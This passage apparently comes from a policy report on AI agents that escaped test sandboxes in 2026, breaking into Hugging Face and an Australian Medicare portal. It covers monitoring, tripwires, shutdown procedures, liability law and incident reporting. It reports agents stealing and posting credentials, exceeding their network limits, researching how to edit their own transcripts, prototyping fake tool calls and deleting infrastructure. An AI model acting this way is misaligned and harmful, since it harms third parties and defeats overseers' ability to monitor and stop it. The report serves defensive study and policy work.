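The busiest day of the campaign was 11 July, both in noze's daily counts and in the replay by Hugging Face. The 7,677 actions recovered from that day average about 320 an hour, or just over five a minute. At this rate, the number of actions the agents take before someone stops them depends on the delay as follows.

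| Time until the stop | Actions let through |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 27 |
| 30 minutes | 160 |
| 1 hour | 320 |
| 5 hours 34 minutes (OpenAI's delay on 19 July) | 1,780 |
| 24 hours | 7,677 |

These are averages, and the agents worked in bursts. Most of their actions also failed, so 27 actions might do no harm, or one of them might do serious harm. On 11 July the agents got Hugging Face's servers to disclose secrets at 04:38 and posted stolen credentials on their message board at 05:04. Stopping the agents within five minutes of the disclosure could have prevented the posting. After half an hour, hundreds of other agents could already read the credentials, so the company would have had to cancel the credentials as well as stop the agents.

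Stopping the agents early matters more than stopping them quickly. On 9 July the recovered actions averaged about 175 an hour, and none had yet reached Hugging Face's production servers. A customer who took six hours to shut the container down that day would have let through about 1,000 actions, far more than one who took five minutes on 11 July. But the agents would have lost their best base before they got into Hugging Face. They might still have found another way in.

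### What to log and which signals to use

The customer should store event logs where code inside the sandbox cannot change them. Wijk and colleagues found that the July agents had researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts and had built working prototypes for faking tool calls. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately saw. On 19 July, agents also deleted some of the containers and storage they had created.

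The useful records are fairly simple:

- when each sandbox started and stopped, which image it ran and whose key started it
- each request to a public endpoint, with the key that the visitor used
- each outbound connection and name lookup, with the time, destination and amount of data
- each use of a credential, recorded by the service that accepted it
- the commands the agent requested, recorded by the harness

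Name lookups can carry data out of a sandbox, and they are easy to overlook. As with the AWS sandbox, this was possible in ChatGPT's code sandbox until OpenAI fixed the flaw in February 2026, according to the SANS article.

The customer should send these records to a separate account that accepts new entries but does not let the sandbox read or delete old ones. Neither a sandbox nor its supporting services should be able to reach the monitoring system's credentials.

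Ordinary warning signs need some adjustment for agent tests. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, recommends alerts when a server program launches a command line or downloader, when something collects credentials, when someone uses those credentials, or when a new program contacts an unusual destination. The first happens constantly on a grader. Elastic also lists signs of an automated attacker that Hugging Face's responders noticed, such as repeating an action that had already worked or following a skilful step with a malformed command, but an agent working normally on a test does these things too.

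The agents were not especially quiet. HiddenLayer calls the operation "extremely noisy" and describes one attack that the agents launched at six copies of a service within six minutes, with identical results. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent seemed to be mapping out what it could do and behaved somewhat cautiously. Both descriptions may be accurate, since an agent can avoid breaking things and still make a lot of noise.

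Misuse is easiest for a customer to spot when the sandbox has a narrow purpose. If a grader should never contact the internet, a single attempt is enough to justify an alert, even if it is to a reputable site. Alerts based on a site's reputation would have missed much of the July traffic, because the agents relied on well-known public services.

| Signal | Grader with no outbound access | Agent with some internet access |
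|---|---|---|
| A compiler or command line starts | Ignore | Ignore |
| An outbound connection, even if blocked | Stop the run | Stop if the destination is not on the allowlist |
| VPN or tunnel software starts | Stop the run | Stop the run |
| The sandbox outlives its time limit | Stop the run | Stop the run |
| Someone uses a planted fake credential | Stop the run | Stop the run |
| Much more data than usual leaves | Stop the run | Pause and ask a person |

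A fake credential can serve as a tripwire. It grants no access and no task requires it, so any attempt to use it is almost certainly unauthorized. OpenAI is adding deception-based tripwires to its research systems but has not described them.

### Who may stop a run

On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring worked and its responders understood much of what they saw, but the test continued. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face, but the earlier warning would help only if the team then stopped the run.

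OpenAI has changed its rules in response. It aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. The people paged may end the experiment. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers. If both 30-minute periods were used in full, about 320 actions would occur at the average rate of 11 July.

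This rule rightly puts the burden of proof on continuing the run, because a mistaken decision to continue can harm a stranger, while a mistaken pause wastes some computing time and perhaps causes a missed deadline. The person on duty should be able to pause a run without permission from the researcher whose results depend on it. But people who often see false alarms will start dismissing them without much thought, so a team should track how many pauses turn out to be mistaken and fix the signals that cause them.

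Small groups have nobody to page at night, so they need automatic stops. Suppose the outside teams in the invented university example submit 1,200 entries a day and the signals wrongly stop 1% of them. The grader would interrupt 12 legitimate entries a day, which the teams could resubmit. That is a minor disruption in exchange for a stop that takes seconds. If several entries trip the same signal, the system should close the whole endpoint until the student has looked at it.

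Responders also need to be able to find everything that needs stopping. OpenAI reported that all workloads using the family of models behind the attack had been shut down by 23 July, but found one more version still running on 29 July. It is now developing tools to halt tests by type of workload, agent or task. A customer can get much of the same benefit by labelling every sandbox with its test and owner, then practising shutting down everything under one label.

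### Suspending a workload and keeping the evidence

The steps below, taken in order, usually let a provider stop the harm from a suspicious sandbox without losing the evidence. Deleting the sandbox immediately would destroy the evidence, and leaving it running in order to watch it would let the harm continue.

1. Cut all of the sandbox's network connections from outside it, so that code inside cannot reverse the change.
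2. Freeze the sandbox and save its memory and disk. Firecracker and gVisor can both save the state of a running sandbox.
3. Turn off any automatic deletion, and copy the connection records to storage that the customer's account cannot change.
4. Suspend the keys that the sandbox could have used, and check whether the same account has started other sandboxes.
5. Tell the customer what happened and how to appeal, using contact details from outside the affected account, since an intruder may control the account.
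6. Search for the same destinations and files in the provider's records of other customers' sandboxes.

If the provider can't save memory quickly, it should cut the network anyway and accept losing some evidence. The saved copy may contain working credentials and stolen data, so only a few people should have access to it, and nobody should restart it with a network connection. The provider should also warn the credentials' owners. Suspending a sandbox on Modal would not have cancelled the Hugging Face credentials that agents had already shared elsewhere.

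### Reports from outsiders

The victim may be the first to notice an attack and may know only the network address it came from. It needs to reach someone at the provider who can act at once. Many internet companies have an "abuse" email address for such reports, and some list a security contact in a file called security.txt on their websites. But an email may go unread over the weekend, when the July agents were busiest, so providers should have a separate channel for attacks in progress, with someone on duty.

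A victim's report to the provider should include the exact times in UTC, the addresses or site names involved, a short sample of the victim's logs and a request to preserve evidence. The provider needs exact times because many customers may share an address. The victim should leave working passwords out of the first message. Before suspending anyone, the provider should check the report against its own connection records, since someone could easily use a false complaint to shut down a rival's leaderboard. If the records match and the attack is still going on, the provider should suspend the customer first and discuss it with them afterwards.

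The operator of a public grader should also put a contact address on the endpoint. This takes little effort and lets a victim or researcher reach the operator without going through the provider.

Companies also need to warn outsiders promptly. Three of the Swarm traces investigators run a startup called Parse, and they learned only in September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. They then found the short links while looking into what the agents had done, which suggests that prompt warnings can also help outsiders find evidence that the companies involved have missed.

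### Customers' privacy

A provider that monitors sandboxes could see unpublished research, an unreleased model's answers or the private solutions to a test. Customers have good reason to worry that monitoring introduced for security will later serve other purposes.

The provider can limit itself to recording which sandbox contacted which address, when, and how much data it sent, though the list of addresses might still show which developer a testing firm is working for. Reading the contents of that data would have been of limited use in July, because the agents had encrypted a significant portion of the files that HiddenLayer recovered, and HiddenLayer could not read those files even with complete copies.

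When connection records show a sandbox contacting Hugging Face, the provider can't tell from the destination alone whether a researcher is downloading a dataset or an intruder is collecting instructions. The customer usually can, and could tell the provider in advance what to expect. For example, the university group might declare that its grader makes no outbound connections and that no submission runs for more than ten minutes. The provider could then raise an alert about any exception without reading anyone's code.

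Customers whose research is unpredictable would find such a declaration hard to write, and they could reasonably decline if their sandboxes have no public endpoint. A provider should require the declaration before it lets strangers run code in a sandbox that can also reach the internet. It should read the contents of a sandbox only with the customer's consent, under a legal order or to stop an attack in progress. If it does so to stop an attack, it should record who looked at what and tell the customer afterwards.

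## Who answers for harm and what must be reported

After an attack, the victim has to pay to investigate it, replace credentials and perhaps warn its own customers. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on who bears these costs when an AI agent breaks into a system during a test. Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) says it is too early to tell whether anyone broke the law in the Hugging Face case. Most of the legal analysis so far comes from law firms that advise companies using agents, and it is more useful for identifying the available arguments than for predicting who would win.

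### Intent in computer-misuse law

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue for their losses. Much of what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face would probably have been a crime if a person had done it. But liability under the statute depends on what a person or company intended or knew, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the intrusion.

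*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) identifies a possible way around this in a provision on reckless damage. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI disregarded a known risk by giving a highly capable model hacking tasks with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside. But the provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and then recklessly causes damage, so the prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

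Schneier asked why the US was not charging OpenAI and how its case differed from the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student released in 1988. Cohen and colleagues also cite the Morris case. An appeals court upheld Morris's conviction in 1991, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended the access but did not have to prove he intended the damage. The cases differ because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI set its agents to attack practice targets behind a barrier that failed.

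Prosecutors could also rely on wilful blindness, the doctrine that someone who deliberately avoids confirming a fact can count as knowing it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests that the doctrine might apply to a company that deploys capable agents and avoids asking how they reach their goals. Intent is hardest to prove when nobody anticipated what the agent did, but ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could make it easier to prove. OpenAI had turned its filters off, and on 27 June its staff saw agents scanning the research network and let the test continue. However, seeing agents scan OpenAI's own network is far from knowing that they would break into another company.

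The closest ruling on an agent's conduct is in a civil case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's AI browser shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts, with the customers' permission, and Amazon alleges that this continued after it told Perplexity to stop. A court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. The court applied the ordinary rules on computer access and gave a lot of weight to Amazon's explicit refusal. A developer that kept a test running after a victim complained would be in a similar position to Perplexity, but OpenAI stopped its July tests before it knew who the victim was.

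In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order may make charges more likely, but it does not change what prosecutors must prove.

UK law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure unauthorised access. Another offence in the Act covers recklessness about impairing a computer, but offenders must still know that what they are doing is unauthorised. It is therefore doubtful that carelessly releasing a dangerous system is a crime under the Act.

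### Negligence

A victim who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused foreseeable harm, but does not have to prove intent. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that legal experts expect most civil suits over rogue agents to rest on negligence, and that foreseeability will be easier to argue if such incidents become more common. An evaluator that leaves a sandbox online in 2027 will struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

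Reasonable precautions are harder to define. Robinson (2026), who publishes on law and technology, describes outbound restrictions, separate credentials and continuous monitoring as recognised good practice, but not yet a settled legal standard for AI evaluations. Many US states also limit negligence claims for purely financial loss, and most of a hacking victim's losses are financial. A civil claim under the CFAA can cover those losses once they reach $5,000, but the victim then has to prove intent, which a negligence claim doesn't require.

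Under a recent California law, AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability just by showing that the system acted autonomously. It can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else caused it. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm sues AI companies, argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law already provides much of what is needed to hold these companies liable. That may be true for a chatbot's users, but it may not be for Hugging Face, which was not using OpenAI's agents as a customer when they attacked it.

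### The case against each party

| Party | Argument for liability | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It knew what the model could do and turned the filters off | It intended no outside access, or relied on an evaluator to close the network |
| Evaluator | It designed the test and could have checked the connection | The developer agreed to the setup |
| Customer running a test | It set the network rules, which the provider's terms made its job | It used the provider's defaults and could not foresee an attack |
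| Provider | It supplied open defaults and might have noticed the misuse | Its platform worked as described, and configuration was the customer's job |
| Owner of a service left open | It let strangers run code without an effective login | The intruder caused the harm, and the owner is a victim too |

OpenAI was both developer and evaluator in July, so it cannot blame a testing firm. It can point to the previously unknown flaw in JFrog's Artifactory software. But Hugging Face would have trouble suing JFrog, because the CFAA excludes claims for negligent software design and the two companies had no dealings over the test.

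Responsibility is more divided in the Irregular incidents, where a developer and its evaluator misunderstood each other about internet access. A court could find both partly at fault.

A developer that publishes its model's weights may not know about a test. Robinson describes how Frontier Security, a US testing firm, ran Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3 with GitHub on the allowlist, and the model copied the answers from there. Nobody outside the test was hurt. If someone had been, it would have been hard to hold Moonshot responsible for an allowlist it did not write, although a victim could argue that Moonshot should have built in stronger safeguards.

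The unnamed Modal customer owned the service that was left open. US courts are generally reluctant to hold people liable for a stranger's wrongdoing, but they make exceptions where the risk was obvious. An endpoint that runs anyone's code and can connect to the whole internet is a good candidate for an exception.

Whether that endpoint required a key is unresolved, and it also matters to any claim the customer might bring against OpenAI. In a 2022 dispute involving LinkedIn, a federal appeals court concluded that the CFAA probably does not cover web pages that anyone can view without logging in. If the grader had no login, OpenAI could argue that its agents' first commands were authorised. This argument would be much weaker for the lasting administrator session that followed, and it would not help with the stolen credentials used at Hugging Face.

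Modal has a strong defence in the contract that divides responsibilities between it and its customers, but that contract does not bind Hugging Face. A provider's position also gets worse once it knows about the misuse. If a victim sends good evidence of an attack in progress and the provider does nothing for two days, it can hardly argue that the harm in that time was unforeseeable.

Victims may also have made mistakes, such as leaving leaked passwords active. In many places a court can reduce their compensation for such mistakes, but the break-in is still unauthorised.

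### What an evaluation contract should settle

The contracts behind the 2026 tests are not public, so nobody outside the companies knows how they divided these duties. A contract between a developer and an evaluator could settle the main questions as follows.

| Question | Suggested term | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who verifies the network? | The evaluator, before every run; the developer receives the results and may repeat the check | Anthropic and Irregular both failed to notice an open connection |
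| Who watches the runs? | The evaluator watches actions and traffic; the developer watches requests to the model | Each has logs that the other lacks |
| Who can stop them? | Either party, immediately and without the other's consent | An argument about the cause should not prolong an attack |
| Who tells affected parties? | The evaluator by default, within 24 hours of identifying them; the developer if the evaluator fails to | Each might otherwise wait for the other |
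| Who pays? | The developer compensates victims first, then recovers the evaluator's share | A victim should not have to wait for the two to agree on fault |

The payment term is the one developers are most likely to resist. They may prefer an indemnity, a promise by the evaluator to cover their losses, but that is worth only as much as the evaluator can pay. Irregular has raised $80 million, while a university group might have no money set aside for claims. Putting all the risk on small evaluators would probably make fewer of them willing to run dangerous tests, without making victims any more likely to be paid. Capping the evaluator's share at what its insurance covers would be more realistic.

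Contracts should also specify who keeps the logs and for how long. Once a lawsuit is reasonably likely, US federal rules can require a party to preserve relevant records, and a court can penalise a party that fails to take reasonable steps to do so. Automatically deleting a sandbox and its logs every night could therefore lead to court penalties as well as hinder the investigation.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, including the risk assessment, the containment measures and who approved it. They think such a record can be an effective defence against a claim of recklessness. The record would help only if someone had checked the measures. If a company signed a form stating that the sandbox had no internet access, but nobody had tested the connection, the form would help the victim's case more than the company's defence.

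### Giving evaluators more access

Outside evaluators want more access to models because limited access can make them miss dangerous abilities. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. At the lowest level, an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers. The middle level adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and substantial information about the model. The highest level gives full access to the model's internals, including the ability to retrain it. The paper also treats time as a form of access. For example, Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

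An evaluator with more access might leak the developer's trade secrets, learn how to bypass the safety filters or use an unfiltered model to carry out an attack. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, their paper, describes seven categories of risk: model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, tampering, bypassed safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended. It matches these with six types of access and assigns security measures to the developer, the evaluator or both.

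Hurel and colleagues published their paper in May 2026, before the summer's incidents became public, and their categories mainly protect the developer and its model. In those incidents, outsiders most needed protection. The shared principles still apply, since limited permissions and expiring access would protect outsiders too, but an evaluator could keep a model's secrets perfectly secure and still let the model attack another company.

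Protecting third parties conflicts less with evaluators' access to models than protecting secrets does. An evaluator can study a model's internals in a sandbox with no internet connection, and allowing more time for a test also leaves more time to check the network. Irregular's short deadlines therefore hurt both the quality and the safety of its tests. The main conflict is that some hacking tests need internet access and disabled filters.

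Charnock and colleagues list confidentiality agreements and agreed rules of engagement among the legal safeguards for deeper access. Any confidentiality agreement should explicitly let the evaluator warn a victim or the authorities without the developer's permission, so that protecting the developer's secrets doesn't take priority over protecting the person its model is attacking.

### Who must report an incident

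California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report such incidents to that state.

California defines a "critical safety incident" more narrowly than the name suggests. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts if it causes death or injury. So does harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

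California's law may not have required OpenAI to report the intrusion into Hugging Face. The intrusion injured nobody, and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. Only the law's provision on deception might apply, and OpenAI could dispute both that there was deception and that catastrophic risk increased. If the law did require a report and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, the report was due by 4 August. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

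Neither law imposes duties on an evaluator, benchmark group or provider that does not train such models itself, so Irregular, Modal and the invented university group would have nothing to report under them. A developer's deadline does not start until it discovers the incident, so if an evaluator takes three weeks to tell the developer, the state hears about it at least three weeks late. The contract should require the evaluator to tell the developer within a day.

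Smaller organisations may have duties under other laws. If an intruder takes personal data from the university group's grader, for example, privacy law may require the group to notify a regulator or the people affected. In the EU, the deadline for telling the regulator is normally 72 hours. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, cloud providers must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, but a break-in confined to one customer's application might not count as significant. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but not their evaluators, to report serious incidents without undue delay.

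Most of these reports go to a government, and breach notices usually come from the organisation that lost the data. No general rule seems to require the company whose agent broke in to tell the victim. The 2026 victims often learned of the break-ins from developers that chose to tell them.

### The Medicare portal and Australia's response

The Australian government became one of those victims. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. It also read parts of the server's program files and left a small test file there. OpenAI found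 no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the incident happened "during internal training and evaluation", and no public information links it to a rented sandbox. The agent wasn't taking a hacking test, so a sandbox needs network limits even when the task looks harmless.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of past runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed an address for security tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. If deadlines like New York's and California's had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August under New York's or 27 August under California's.

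The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which the government ordered, finds that both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure were inadequate. It also finds that the government's procedures worked for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise a novel incident like this one.

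The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, with deadlines. These incidents would include misaligned behaviour as well as intrusions. Another is to look at ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), these measures could include legal protections like those that already limit how the government may use information companies share about cyber attacks.

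The review also suggests that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company that developed a model could be guilty if the model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Australia already has a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent foreign bribery. The new offence would avoid the problem of intent, because prosecutors would look at the company's precautions instead of its aims. But as described, it covers only developers, so an evaluator that left internet access on or a customer that left an endpoint open could still escape it.

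The proposed offence could also undermine the reporting proposal, since a company that fears prosecution has a reason to keep quiet about a near miss. Legal protection for prompt reports would reduce this problem, provided it did not protect a company from the consequences of serious harm.

None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. The Australian government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, along with a regulator that could impose significant penalties. It is considering whether to require AI companies to notify it quickly of incidents and allow independent evaluation of their models. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare incident.

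### Guidance on test environments

Two days after releasing the recommendations, the government published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance from its cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate. The guidance covers tests in which agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests with reduced safeguards. Its main advice applies to several of the year's failures.

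| Advice | Failure in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Work out in advance how agents could misuse tools, permissions and networks | OpenAI's agents turned a package mirror into a message board and a route to the internet |
| Limit permissions and use short-lived credentials | OpenAI's mirror issued anonymous tokens that lasted a year |
| Test emergency shutdown | OpenAI began stopping its tests more than five hours after an alert on 19 July |
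| Do not rely only on prompts or the model's own safeguards | Irregular's environments were online although the prompts said otherwise |
| Use lessons from incidents to improve later tests | OpenAI resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and agents got through the rebuilt mirror the next day |

The advice is sound but aimed mainly at senior leaders and security staff in organisations that test AI. Someone who puts a grader online for other people's agents, as happened on Modal, might not realise the advice applies to them.

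The nearest US and UK equivalent seems to be *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, joint guidance from the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand). The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended it in July for its advice on designing, deploying and operating agents. Neither the US nor the UK appears to have published separate government guidance on test environments. AISI's October account of its own repairs is useful to other evaluators but sets no rules for them. Robinson notes that US federal policy on private evaluation environments remains voluntary.

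Courts often consult non-binding guidance when they decide what precautions were reasonable. A victim could use the Australian document, perhaps even in another country, to argue that a careless evaluator should have known better. The university group could use it in its defence if the student had followed it and kept the results of each network check.
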